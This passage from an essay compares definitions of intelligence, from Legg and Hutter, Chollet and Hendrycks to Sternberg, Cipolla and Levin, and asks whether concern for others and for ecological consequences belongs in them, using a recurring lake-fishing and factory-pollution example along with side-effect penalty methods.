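Concern for the village can enter through the reward. Some environments in the sum reward the agent for the villagers' welfare and others for their suffering, and a highly intelligent agent does well in both kinds. The second kind need not be much more complex than the first, because turning a reward for welfare into a reward for suffering takes little more than reversing a sign. If an agent has a concern of its own, separate from the reward, that concern lowers its universal intelligence wherever acting on it loses reward, as refusing to hurt anyone would in the second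 kind. This fits Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, but a definition can't show that such agents are possible.

The preference for simplicity may also make ecological goals count for less. A short program can compute a reward based on the weight of a catch, but a reward that tracked the health of an ecosystem over several centuries would probably need a much longer program, and would therefore count for far less in the sum.

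Legg and Hutter also leave out the resources an agent uses. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider such additions either unnecessary or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. By the same argument, a machine that needs its own power station is no less intelligent than one that runs on a battery, if both achieve the same results. Under their definition, pollution from the power station would matter only if it affected the machine's reward.

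### Learning new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thinks that performance on tasks is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can "buy" it by giving a system enough knowledge or practice. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some detail, each task contributes

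value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the solution has to differ from what was enough in practice.

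For example, suppose two programs learn to manage an unfamiliar lake equally well. The generalization difficulty is 0.5, and both programs have priors of 0.2. A program that needed 0.3 of experience scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, before weighting by the task's value and the skill reached. One that needed 0.8 scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. The program that needed less experience therefore counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

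Chollet's definition involves a kind of foresight, though only for the sake of the learner's own future performance. The learner has to be ready for situations it has not met. Chollet gives the example of a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest way to get as much candy as possible. This child would be badly prepared for later life, whereas games and seemingly useless facts help children deal with the unexpected.

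The formula has no term for damage to anyone else. Chollet assumes that the system tries to become skilled and does not model why. He suggests that other definitions might also consider "risk efficiency", but by this he means avoiding risks to the system itself while it learns. A program that killed all the fish in three practice lakes would score as high as a more careful program if it learned as much from as little information.

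Concern for ecological and long-term consequences could affect the values assigned to tasks, which Chollet acknowledges are subjective. For example, someone could assign a high value to managing lakes for the good of the villages around them. The result would measure how efficiently a system can learn to do this, but not whether it would do so when another task offered a greater reward. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that acquiring skills covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that acquiring them efficiently is one sign of it.

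*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definitions, raises a narrower worry than *On a measure of intelligence* does. Chollet tests his idea with abstract puzzles that people find easy, and a high score might show an aptitude for such puzzles more than general intelligence. The 2026 paper also finds that Chollet's definition applies whether or not a system sets its own goals. A system that only solves the puzzles people give it may never have to choose between its own benefit and someone else's, so its scores can't show what it would choose.

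### Artificial general intelligence

Companies and researchers often describe their aim as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated person. They adapt the tests that psychologists use for people and divide the score equally among ten abilities:

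- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues count a score of 100 per cent as AGI. They gave GPT-4 (2023) 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) 57 per cent.

The test comes closest to covering side effects in a sample microeconomics question, which asks for a definition and an example of a positive externality. An externality is an effect on people who are not party to a transaction, and pollution is the standard negative example. But a system can skip economics and still earn the full 2 per cent for social science, because it only has to be proficient in any two of five subjects, such as psychology and geography. Planning, the ability most directly related to foresight, is worth 1 per cent, and the sample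 task is to arrange a two-week trip to three cities.

The test includes morality as a kind of knowledge. To earn the common-sense marks, a system must score above 80 per cent on a set of questions about everyday right and wrong. One sample question is whether people would typically be angry about an act of extreme cruelty. The employee who knew that the fish would die could answer such questions perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat some dangerous abilities separately. For instance, they define "Pandemic AI" as an AI that can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and say that it could arrive before or after AGI.

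Another well-known proposal, *Levels of AGI* by Morris and colleagues, ranks systems by how well they perform and the range of tasks they can do, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Neither scale measures how a system's work affects other people.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most "economically valuable work". Whether this definition accounts for harm depends on what "valuable" means. If it means work that somebody will pay for, it includes designing a process that pollutes a river but excludes cleaning the river for free. An economist might instead subtract the damage to others from the work's value. Even then, the definition only compares machines with people, who may also pollute while doing the same work. The Charter separately states the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which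 would be redundant if the definition already required it.

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. By that standard, saving money by polluting would bring a system closer to AGI, unless fines or lawsuits used up the savings. Hendrycks and colleagues object instead that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

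### Penalties for side effects

Researchers who want machines to avoid collateral damage can change the reward and leave the definition of intelligence as it is. One method subtracts a penalty:

new reward = r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, and d measures how much the agent has changed the world relative to a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. The designer chooses β (beta), which sets how much the change matters.

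Two well-known proposals measure d differently. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, including Legg, proposed relative reachability in 2018. Their method penalizes the agent for any situation that it could have brought about from the baseline but that has become harder or impossible to reach. Emptying the lake rules out every future with fish in it, so it gets a large penalty. Taking 5 tonnes gets a small one, because the stock recovers.

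Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2019, penalizes an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of extra goals, compared with doing nothing. Gains in ability count as well as losses, so the method also discourages the agent from gathering power it doesn't need for the task.

At a discount factor γ of 0.90, emptying the lake is worth 55 tonnes more than the lasting harvest. If the penalty for emptying it is worth more than 55 tonnes, and the lasting harvest incurs almost no penalty, the agent chooses the lasting harvest. The penalty changes the agent's objective but not its ability to predict and plan. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the designer has moved the same agent to a different environment, so its universal intelligence stays the same.

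The penalties are also an imperfect substitute for concern. Both methods protect what the agent could still do, which may not be what the villagers need. An agent that took the village's fish for ten years, but could easily restock the lake, might receive only a small penalty. A penalty on irreversible change can also discourage good changes, such as wiping out a disease. And if the designer sets β too low, so that the penalty is worth only 40 tonnes, the agent still empties the lake.

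### Is a neutral measure really neutral?

The main argument for leaving values out of the definition is that very different agents can then be compared. IQ scores compare people with other people, so they can't be used for a fly or a chess program. Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for all of them. If the scale included concern for others, researchers would have to agree on whose welfare matters, and how much, before they could compare two programs. Measuring success by survival or number of offspring would avoid that problem, but Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might then be the most intelligent life on Earth.

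A measure that is neutral about goals also helps people anticipate harm. A capable agent with bad aims is more dangerous than an incompetent one with the same aims. If an agent's lack of concern for ecological and long-term consequences lowered its intelligence score, it could look less dangerous than it is.

Ease of measurement is a weaker argument. The exact formula is impossible to compute, so any real test would have to sample environments and approximate their complexity. Testers could measure concern similarly, by putting a village beside the lake and recording how much reward an agent gives up to leave the villagers some fish. That would be a reason to report concern as a second number, which a goal-directed definition allows.

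Critics can object that the reward hides a choice of values. In the lake example, somebody had to decide to count the catch but not the village. Legg and Hutter say that universal intelligence does not depend on "any subjective criteria", but they acknowledge that reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment. The universe contains no rewards. They say a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret what happens and reward the agent accordingly.

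Legg and Hutter have a partial answer, because their formula covers every reward rule that a computer could apply, so nobody has to pick one. But the weights still depend on the choice of reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure complexity. They concede that a different choice can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines. A practical test would also require choosing tasks, because testers can try only a limited number. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their equal weights are one of many possible schemes. In their collection of definitions, Legg and Hutter accept that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

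So the objection shows that these measures aren't free of values, but it doesn't show that concern is part of intelligence. Testers who cared about the village could include its welfare in the reward. They would then learn how well an agent can look after a village when that is its goal, but not whether it would do so without the reward.

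## Definitions built on good results for others and the world

Sternberg has tried harder than most writers to include good results for others in the definition of intelligence. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, his adaptive intelligence depends on what an agent does to the village by the lake. Much of his case relies on the word "adaptation".

### The argument from adaptation

Sternberg set out the argument in 2019. In outline, it has four steps:

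1. Almost every definition of intelligence involves adapting to the environment.
2. IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century.
3. People with high measured ability nevertheless help to cause climate change, air pollution and antibiotic resistance, which threaten human survival.
4. Behaviour that threatens a species' survival is not adaptive, so IQ tests do not measure intelligence in the sense of adaptation.

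He cites estimates that air pollution kills about 4.2 million people a year, that climate change may eventually kill more than 250,000 a year, and that a million species face extinction. He also points out that the same species produced both the people clever enough to invent antibiotics and the people who overuse them until they stop working. But these are usually different people, so it is hard to blame the overuse on the inventors' kind of intelligence.

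The psychologist James Flynn documented a rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade. Test publishers kept the average at 100 by repeatedly resetting the scale. Sternberg (2018), in *Speculations on the Role of Successful Intelligence in Solving Contemporary World Problems*, notes that 30 points separate an average score from a gifted one, or from the borderline of intellectual disability. At that rate of increase, the average person in 1900 would score about 70 by today's standards. Yet most people in 1900 could run a household, learn a trade and bring up children, so the rise can't have been a simple increase in everyday competence.

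Flynn thinks scores rose because modern life made people more willing to reason about hypothetical situations. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria had found that peasants in Central Asia often refused to do this because the questions seemed silly. If much of the rise came from a change of habit, people may not have become much cleverer in general, and it is less surprising that the world's problems persisted despite the 30-point gain.

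The argument also needs more than a correlation between two trends. Industrialisation paid for schools, which probably raised IQ scores, and it also increased coal burning. Judged by population growth alone, humans did extremely well. In the introduction to his book *Adaptive Intelligence*, Sternberg gives the world population as under 2.6 billion in 1950 and a projected 9.8 billion in 2050. He regards this growth as a danger, because so many people will need food and water, but he also lists falling fertility among the signs of trouble. He may be right to worry about both, but the claim that humans are badly adapted is largely a forecast.

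The biggest weakness in Sternberg's argument is probably its use of the word "adaptation". Experts who include adaptation in a definition of intelligence usually mean a person's ability to cope with new situations, whereas Sternberg's conclusion concerns the survival of the species. Biologists also distinguish an adaptation, a trait that spread because it helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, from adaptive behaviour, which helps the animal now. The human taste for sugar is probably an adaptation, though it now makes many people ill. Intelligence could likewise have evolved because it helped people survive, and it would still be intelligence even if it were now leading them to ruin.

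### Other ways out of the paradox

Sternberg thinks it is a paradox that a species with rising intelligence should behave self-destructively, and he considers several explanations before offering his own.

General intelligence might have nothing to do with biological adaptation. Sternberg replies by asking what else intelligence is for, and remarks that if a species were intelligent enough to extinguish itself, nobody would be left to settle the argument. A critic could answer that intelligence, like a good singing voice, needn't have a purpose beyond what each person uses it for.

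Another possibility is that intelligence helps individuals adapt, rather than species. Sternberg says researchers assume this by default, since they check their tests against grades, job ratings and similar measures. He objects that these reflect Western ideas of success. He and his colleagues studied Yup'ik children in Alaska who could drive a dog sled for many miles across frozen tundra without obvious landmarks, a journey he thinks most of their teachers would not survive. This is good evidence that school-style tests miss important abilities. But a child driving the sled is achieving a goal in a difficult environment, which is what Legg and Hutter mean by intelligence, and can do so without any concern for others.

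One suggestion is that intelligent life tends to destroy itself once its civilisation reaches a certain point. Sternberg rejects this because he defines intelligence as adaptive, so a set of skills that proves fatal would not count as intelligence. His argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that definition.

Finally, the cause might be something other than intelligence, such as greed, narcissism or a lack of wisdom. Sternberg had already tried to deal with this by making wisdom a part of intelligence, alongside creative, analytical and practical skills, but he now considers that only a partial success. Suppose that someone designs a weapon that could end civilisation, and scores 9 out of 10 for each of the other three skills but 1 for wisdom. The average is still 7. Sternberg concedes that such a designer could count as quite intelligent unless high intelligence strictly requires wisdom.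 If the lowest of the four scores set the total, the designer would get 1. But an equally unwise person with no talent for designing weapons would also get 1, so the total would not show which of them was more dangerous.

### From personal success to a common good

Sternberg's earlier idea of successful intelligence did not require intelligence to serve others. By the time of a January 2018 article, he had added wise thinking, which directs the other skills towards a common good. Yet he wrote in that article that adaptive skills are "for oneself, not for society or the world as a whole". He also named Hitler and Stalin as people who used intelligence for bad ends, which makes sense only if intelligence is separate from its use. In October 2019, Sternberg called individual adaptation "a biologically vacuous concept".

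| Version | What it involves | Who should benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Successful intelligence, original | Skill in getting what one wants from life | The person |
| Successful intelligence, 2018 | Planning one's life well, with wise thinking | The person and the common good |
| Adaptive intelligence, 2019 | Behaviour that helps the species or one's genes survive | The species, or one's own descendants |
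| Adaptive intelligence, 2021 | Adapting to present problems and anticipating future ones | Oneself, others and future generations |

Later versions of the definition add more requirements. In *Are “Extracurricular” Activities Really Extracurricular?*, adaptive intelligence includes the skills and attitudes that people need to create a better world. The publisher's description of Sternberg's book defines adaptive intelligence as "the use of collective talent in service of the common good", which makes it a way of using talent rather than a talent. People would then need another word for the talent itself, since somebody can have it and use it badly. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, education professor Don Ambrose praises Sternberg's "more ethical conception of intelligence". Critics could accept that description and say that Sternberg has added ethics to the definition of intelligence.

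### Why rising scores left the problems unsolved

In *The Emerging Role of Intelligence in the World of the Future*, Sternberg (2018) collected other psychologists' explanations of why such serious problems remained after IQ scores rose. His own answer, in the editorial *Why Real-World Problems Go Unresolved and What We Can Do about It*, was that society rewards analytical skills so heavily that they crowd out creative, practical and wise thinking. Because people have limited working memory, attention and mental speed, he thinks more of one kind of thinking can mean less of another. He presented this as a personal view that went beyond the research.

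In *Intellectual Brilliance and Presidential Performance*, Simonton (2018) suggested that problems might have grown exponentially while IQ scores rose linearly. He also thought leaders' intellect might matter more than the public's, because leaders have the power to carry out experts' solutions.

Stanovich (2018), in *How to Think Rationally about World Problems*, argued that many problems, including violence, hunger and poverty, shrank while IQ scores rose. He attributed some of the remaining problems to a lack of rationality, which means holding true beliefs and choosing the actions that best serve one's goals. He borrowed a thought experiment from Jonathan Baron in which everyone in North America takes a pill that increases their working memory. Both expected people to keep using useless treatments and making bad investments, but to do so faster.

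Stanovich's idea of rational action, like Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, is neutral about goals. He explains pollution and climate change differently from hunger, saying that people have conflicting values on these issues. Measures against pollution can slow economic growth, and in cities where he has lived, the cost of driving pushed poorer people onto buses but didn't change his own habits. He thinks it is biased to assume that everyone would agree with you about the trade-off if they were wiser.

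This objection to Sternberg is serious, because he wants people to balance their own interests against those of others, and somebody has to decide how much each interest counts. But Stanovich describes the present level of pollution as a compromise between people with different values, and people who will be born in 2100 had no part in it.

Baron (2018), in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, blames failures of government for those problems. The trait he most wants in citizens is actively open-minded thinking, which means looking fairly for evidence on both sides and being no more confident than the evidence allows. He describes a study by Perkins and colleagues, who asked students to write down their thoughts on disputed questions, such as whether more money would improve schools. Most students gave more arguments for their own side. When the researchers asked them to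 try harder to think of arguments for each side, they produced many for the other side and very few new ones for their own. They evidently had the ability to think of opposing arguments but hadn't used it.

Baron counts open-mindedness as part of intelligence because it helps people achieve their rational goals, whatever those are. He therefore agrees with Sternberg that intelligence includes habits as well as abilities, but he doesn't make concern for others part of it. He treats cosmopolitanism, roughly a concern for people beyond one's own country, as a separate norm that a democracy needs.

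In *Critical Thinking* (2021), Halpern and Dunn similarly proposed critical thinking as a model of intelligence for real-world problems. Sternberg welcomed the idea in *The Intelligent Attitude* and described critical thinking, in his own terms, as a combination of analytical and practical intelligence. That combination leaves out wisdom, so a polluter could also be good at critical thinking.

### Cockroaches and bacteria

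If intelligence means successful adaptation, some very simple creatures seem more intelligent than people. Cockroaches have existed for roughly 300 million years, and Sternberg expects both them and bacteria to outlast humans.

Sternberg answers by distinguishing narrow from broad adaptation. Narrow adaptation means changing oneself to fit the environment, for example by putting on a coat. Broad adaptation also includes shaping the environment, for example by heating the house, and selecting a new one, for example by moving to Spain. Sternberg ranks cockroaches low despite their long record of survival because they have only a limited ability to shape or select their environments.

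Humans again rank highest if intelligence means broad adaptation, which is awkward because burning coal, draining marshes and clearing forests all count as shaping the environment. Sternberg accepts that humans are uniquely good at this but complains that they often do it destructively. He is therefore using two standards, the ability to shape the environment and the quality of the result, and a goal-directed definition needs only the first.

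Shaping the environment can't be enough for intelligence without some foresight. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria began to fill the atmosphere with oxygen, which eventually made animal life possible and was probably poisonous to many microbes of the time. Few if any human projects have changed the planet as much, but nobody thinks that cyanobacteria planned this.

Some biologists are willing to widen the definition. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* treats Sternberg's work as part of a move away from IQ and towards adaptive behaviour. It also mentions that Alfred Binet, who helped create the first widely used intelligence test, concluded that protozoa were intelligent.

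Sternberg also praises the San of southern Africa, who he says have lived in harmony with nature for over 100,000 years. Restraint may well be part of the reason, but a long record doesn't prove concern for nature, because a small population with simple tools can leave its surroundings intact without trying.

### Genes, individuals and groups

Sternberg says that evolutionary biologists "scarcely pay attention to individuals" because they want to understand adaptation in species and other large groups. This gets much of the field's history backwards. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American biologist George C. Williams argued against explaining traits by the good of the species. When fast deer escape predators and slow ones don't, the result is a herd of fast deer, and this doesn't require selection for the good of the herd.

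Williams also considered why many species produce roughly equal numbers of males and females. A herd could grow faster with few males, because one male can father many young. Selection on individuals explains the roughly equal numbers, since parents of sons have more grandchildren when males are scarce.

Sternberg says that his argument works equally well whether the danger is to the species or to one's own genes. That is true of a disaster that kills everyone, but not of damage to a shared resource. In the earlier example of ten factories on a lake, each owner gains $80,000 a year by dumping waste, whatever the others do. If richer owners raise more children, dumping is adaptive for an owner's genes because it spreads them better than treating the waste does, but it is maladaptive for the group because all ten owners have fewer children when they all dump.

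Sternberg's book *Adaptive Intelligence* describes a clever farmer who lets his cattle eat more than their share of a common pasture. Other farmers copy him, and eventually the grass runs out. Sternberg asks how intelligent the farmers really were, but a farmer who held back alone would still have lost the grass.

Natural selection can also ruin a population. In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported experiments in which they mixed cooperative soil bacteria with strains that exploited them. Some exploiters became so common that the population crashed and, in some cases, died out.

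Sternberg gets more support from biologists such as David Sloan Wilson, who think that selection acts on groups as well as on individuals (multilevel selection). Suppose restrained and greedy animals live together on each of two separate pastures, the young behave like their parents, and the parents die after breeding. If p is the share of restrained animals on a pasture, each restrained animal has 1 + 2p young on average and each greedy one has 1.5 + 2p. Restraint helps everyone on the pasture, but greedy animals always have more young on average than their restrained neighbours.

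| Pasture | Parents (restrained, greedy) | Young (restrained, greedy) | Restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 20 | 208, 62 | Falls from 80% to 77% |
| B | 20, 80 | 28, 152 | Falls from 20% to 16% |
| Both | 100, 100 | 236, 214 | Rises from 50% to 52% |

Restraint loses ground on each pasture but gains overall, because pasture A produces 270 young and pasture B only 180. An equation by the geneticist George Price separates the two effects:

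change in restrained share = Cov(W, p) ÷ W̄ + average of (W × Δp) ÷ W̄

W is the average number of young per animal on a pasture, W̄ is the average for both pastures, and Δp is the change in the restrained share within a pasture. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when pastures with a larger restrained share produce more young per animal. In this example, competition between the pastures adds 6.0 percentage points to the restrained share and competition within them subtracts 3.6, for a net gain of 2.4. Restraint can keep gaining only if the animals regularly regroup in a way that leaves some pastures with a much larger restrained share than others.

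Selection between groups can have large effects in practice. In the 1990s, William Muir bred caged hens by choosing whole families according to how well they did together, and deaths fell sharply within a few generations. Choosing the best individual layers can instead favour aggressive birds that harm their cage-mates.

However, all nations share one atmosphere, like animals on a single pasture. With only one pasture, the covariance is zero, and the only competition left is the one that greedy animals win. Nations do compete with each other, but a nation that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with its rivals. Selection between groups can also favour hostility to outsiders, and Sternberg deplores tribalism. Multilevel selection therefore gives him a fair reason to take group adaptation seriously, but not to expect adaptation for the good of the whole species.

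### One person's share, and luck

Someone with average emissions produces about one eight-billionth of the world's total. If climate change kills 250,000 people a year, and each person is responsible in proportion to their emissions, the average person's share is about 1/32,000 of a death a year, or 1/400 over an 80-year lifetime. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that a tiny share can still matter to someone who cares about strangers. A person's own emissions add almost nothing to the danger to their own life, so self-preservation gives them almost no reason to cut emissions, and the reason has to come from concern for others.

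Baron doubts that individual restraint can solve such problems. He thinks people will sacrifice only so much for others, and need governments to provide alternatives. Fishers, he says, won't reduce their catch to a sustainable level unless they face punishment for overfishing. An intelligent response to overfishing might then be to vote for limits and keep fishing until they take effect, which would look maladaptive if judged only by its effect on fish stocks.

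In the book *Adaptive Intelligence*, Sternberg calls environmental destruction a slow "mass suicide". When a reviewer rejected the idea, he replied that suicide can be collective and gradual. But suicide involves an intention to die, and people can ruin a shared resource without any of them intending to. Sternberg's comparison of humanity to a drunk driver who takes the family into the sea fits better, because a reckless driver can crash without wanting to.

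Luck is another problem for a definition based on results. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer, helped to introduce both leaded petrol and the refrigerants known as CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s. CFCs seemed safe, and scientists only showed in 1974, thirty years after Midgley died, that they could destroy the ozone layer. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, however, and Midgley had suffered from lead poisoning himself. Both products did enormous harm, but only leaded petrol is good evidence that he reasoned badly or cared too little.

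Sternberg seems to accept this distinction. He says people who once believed fat was the main cause of obesity may have been adaptively intelligent, because they accepted the best scientific evidence of the time. This is sensible, but it makes foresight the test of intelligence instead of outcome. People who hold a goal-directed definition can also praise someone for using the best evidence.

### Whether IQ tests are neutral

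Sternberg expects critics to say that climate change is a matter of values and so does not belong in a definition of intelligence. He answers that IQ tests reflect values too. Somebody decided that continuing a series of numbers was worth testing, and he asks why that decision should count as neutral when preventing the destruction of the species does not.

Sternberg is right that choosing test questions involves values, but once the questions are chosen, people with very different values can agree that 10 comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. In the education magazine Kappan, he says that answers to adaptive intelligence problems are generally not right or wrong. In his view, a good answer uses "positive ethical values" to balance different interests and promote a common good. Two examiners who disagree about the common good may therefore give the same answer different marks, even if both understand it.

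This scoring is also in some tension with Sternberg's 2019 argument that biological survival is a standard common to all cultures and that cultural values should play a smaller part. Survival and ethics can conflict. For example, a dictatorship that strictly limited how many children people had might improve the species' chances of survival, but many people would still think it wrong.

Sternberg cites the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities' definition of intellectual disability in support of his view. The definition supports looking beyond IQ when diagnosing a disability, but it uses "intelligence" in the narrower way that he opposes. The association says that intellectual functioning is "also called intelligence" and describes it as general mental capacity, such as learning, reasoning and problem solving. It lists everyday social and practical skills separately,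 as adaptive behaviour.

### Cipolla's intelligent people and bandits

The Italian economic historian Carlo Cipolla offered a simpler definition based on results. His satirical 1976 essay *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity* classifies people by how their actions affect themselves and others.

| | Others gain | Others lose |
|---|---|---|
| **The person gains** | Intelligent | Bandit |
| **The person loses** | Helpless | Stupid |

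Someone who harms others and neither gains nor loses also counts as stupid. The employee who got a raise for the polluting process is a bandit. Cipolla thought bandits were closer to intelligence if they gained more than others lost, and closer to stupidity if they gained less. When one factory owner on the lake dumps waste, the owner gains $80,000 and the other nine lose $180,000 between them, so the owner is a bandit closer to stupidity. When all ten dump, each harms the others and ends up $100,000 worse off than if nobody had dumped, which fits Cipolla's description of stupidity. Each owner reasons the same way in both cases, but the first compares one owner dumping with that owner not dumping, while the second compares all ten dumping with none dumping.

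Because Cipolla looks at actual gains and losses, the careless employee whose cheap solvent happened to be harmless can count as intelligent. A nurse who catches a fatal disease while saving patients is classed as helpless. Sternberg could call the nurse wise, since the interests he balances include the patients'. Cipolla's scheme is still useful for describing how people affect each other, but it doesn't measure how well they think.

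### Socially minded intelligence

Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024), in *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, also want to include other people in the definition, but for a different purpose. They ask readers to imagine surviving a plane crash on a desert island with a group of strangers. A high IQ and a close-knit group would both help. They focus on a further advantage, the ability to act together, split into smaller groups or go off alone as the situation demands.

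An individual's socially minded intelligence is the extent to which they can perceive, think and act with others to pursue their own goals. A group's is the extent to which its members can switch between acting alone and acting together in ways that serve the group's goals. Bingley and colleagues suggest measuring it in individuals by their social abilities, how much the people around them share a sense of identity with them, and how well everyone's goals match. Someone can therefore become more intelligent in this sense just by joining a more suitable group.

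Despite its name, this kind of intelligence doesn't require concern for others. Bingley and colleagues build on Legg and Hutter's definition and deliberately leave out the choice of main goals, partly because people give AI systems theirs. In one of their examples, a researcher who wants to be first author on as many papers as possible may do better in a divided laboratory that allows this than in a friendly one that shares credit equally.

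If the ten factory owners trust each other and all want a clean lake, they can agree to stop dumping waste in it. But if their waste harmed only a village downstream, the same trust and shared goals could help them hide it.

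## Definitions drawn from biology and ecology

The factory owners can live with their secret because the harm falls on other people. Some biologists and earth scientists question how sharp the line between self and others is. They think an intelligent being can be larger than one animal with one brain. If it included the village and the river, poisoning the river would be a kind of self-harm. Three accounts draw the boundary of such a being around different things: everything an agent cares about, an organism plus its environment, and a whole planet.

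### The cognitive light cone

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, compares minds by their cognitive light cones, which show how far an agent's largest goals extend in space and time. He borrowed the image from physics, where an event's future light cone is the region of space and time that a light signal from the event could reach. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, gives three examples. A bacterium tries to manage the sugar concentration around it, with a little memory and prediction. A dog has wider concerns, but it probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can have goals that extend beyond their own lifetimes, such as planting an oak forest.

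The cone covers an agent's goals, not what it can sense or affect. People damaged the ozone layer for decades before anyone had a goal concerning it. Doctor and colleagues therefore draw a second, physical cone for the states an agent can reach. A chess player who hopes for a checkmate that the remaining pieces can't deliver cares about a state they can't reach. A player who misses a checkmate ten moves away could reach it but doesn't see far enough ahead to aim for it.

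Three definitions connect the cone to care. Stress is the gap between an agent's present state and its best one, so a bacterium short of sugar is under stress. Care is concern for relieving stress. Intelligence is how capable an agent is of identifying stress and seeking relief from it. An agent that monitors its own condition could use the same mechanisms to treat other agents' stress as a problem to solve. It would then have larger goals and so, by this definition, more intelligence.

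The best biological example is cooperation between cells. Many neighbouring cells connect through tiny channels called gap junctions, which let molecules pass directly from one cell into the next. When a burst of calcium caused by an injury spreads from one cell to the next, the second cell can't tell whose injury it was. Doctor and colleagues say the cells cooperate because the self has grown, not because they have become less selfish. Cells that lose these connections may start treating the rest of the body as outside environment, which is how the paper describes cancer.

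The ten factory owners on the lake lack such channels. If they felt each other's losses as fully as their own, none would dump waste. Partial concern would also be enough. An owner who valued each dollar the others lost at 45 cents would count their $180,000 loss as $81,000, just above the private gain of $80,000.

Receiving a signal about someone's pain is different from wanting to relieve it, since a torturer also needs to know what hurts. Outward-facing sensors can therefore improve foresight without adding any concern for others.

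### Whether a large goal is a kind one

In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva vows to achieve awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. Doctor and colleagues recommend this vow as a design principle for intelligence. Before taking it, a person might plan for ecosystems across the globe, or for space travel many generations from now, but these goals have limits. The vow covers every being at every time, so the care cone becomes infinite while the physical cone stays the same size.

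This is a problem if the size of the cone measures ability. Doctor and colleagues admit that a new bodhisattva will function much as before, yet on their diagram someone who has just taken the vow is far ahead of an ecologist with a lifetime of experience. They also describe intelligence as competence in reaching goals despite obstacles, which can give a different ranking. A child who wants to end all wars would rank high on the diagram because the goal is very large, but low in competence because the child has almost no idea how to achieve it.

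A conqueror's goals can also span continents and decades. Doctor and colleagues consider someone who vows to subjugate everyone in time and space for their own pleasure. They argue that this person has much less to learn than a bodhisattva, because personal desires are limited and fairly predictable (people mostly want pleasure, wealth and health), while a bodhisattva has to discover what each of countless beings needs.

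This argument is strongest when the tyrant is lazy. A successful conqueror has to anticipate how millions of people will resist, and some conquerors want an empire or a faith to outlast them, which has little to do with personal pleasure. Doctor and colleagues come closer to addressing this problem when they discuss Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture who wants nothing for himself and tries to prevent every being's awakening. They concede that his concerns seem to cover as much space and time as the bodhisattva's. They answer that he only wants to keep things as they are, which takes less measuring and changing than helping everyone develop.

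However, keeping things as they are can be hard work. A prison governor has to respond to every new escape plan, and Māra has to guard all of humanity. By this reasoning, a well-intentioned person who spends forty years keeping a lake exactly as it is would also show less intelligence than a developer whose plans for the shore keep changing, because the first person's goal is static. Caring for distant people does require a cone that reaches them, but someone who means them harm can have a cone of the same size.

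Doctor and colleagues also ask what determines a system's goals. They mention xenobots, small clusters of frog skin cells that behave coherently even though natural selection did not shape that behavior. In *Ingressing Minds*, a 2025 preprint, Levin suggested that some patterns of form and mind come from a non-physical space, like the one in which some philosophers place mathematical truths, and enter the world through bodies and machines. Most biologists would want a great deal of evidence for this, and even if Levin is right, the patterns are not necessarily kind.

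### Duties to other beings

Based on the link between care and intelligence, Doctor and colleagues suggest that our duties to any being should depend on how much care it can show for those around it, now or potentially. They ask whether you would owe your spouse any less after a surgeon replaced one kidney with an engineered one, then several organs, then part of the brain. What someone is made of seems the wrong test of what we owe them, and so does whether they evolved or came from a factory. They also propose that engineers create only beings with a large capacity for compassion.

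The kidney example is persuasive about materials, but it doesn't show that care should take their place. A fish may feel pain without caring for any other fish. A person in the last stage of dementia may have permanently lost the ability to care for anyone. Many philosophers would base our duties to both on their capacity to suffer. That basis also fits the bodhisattva vow better, since the vow covers all sentient beings, whether or not they care about anyone.

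The paper reports no experiment in which more caring agents solved problems better than less caring ones, so its hypothesis that artificial general intelligence would require care remains open. Researchers could test part of it by building two learning systems that differ only in whether they respond to others' stress, then comparing how well each learns tasks that don't affect anyone else's welfare.

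### Organism plus environment

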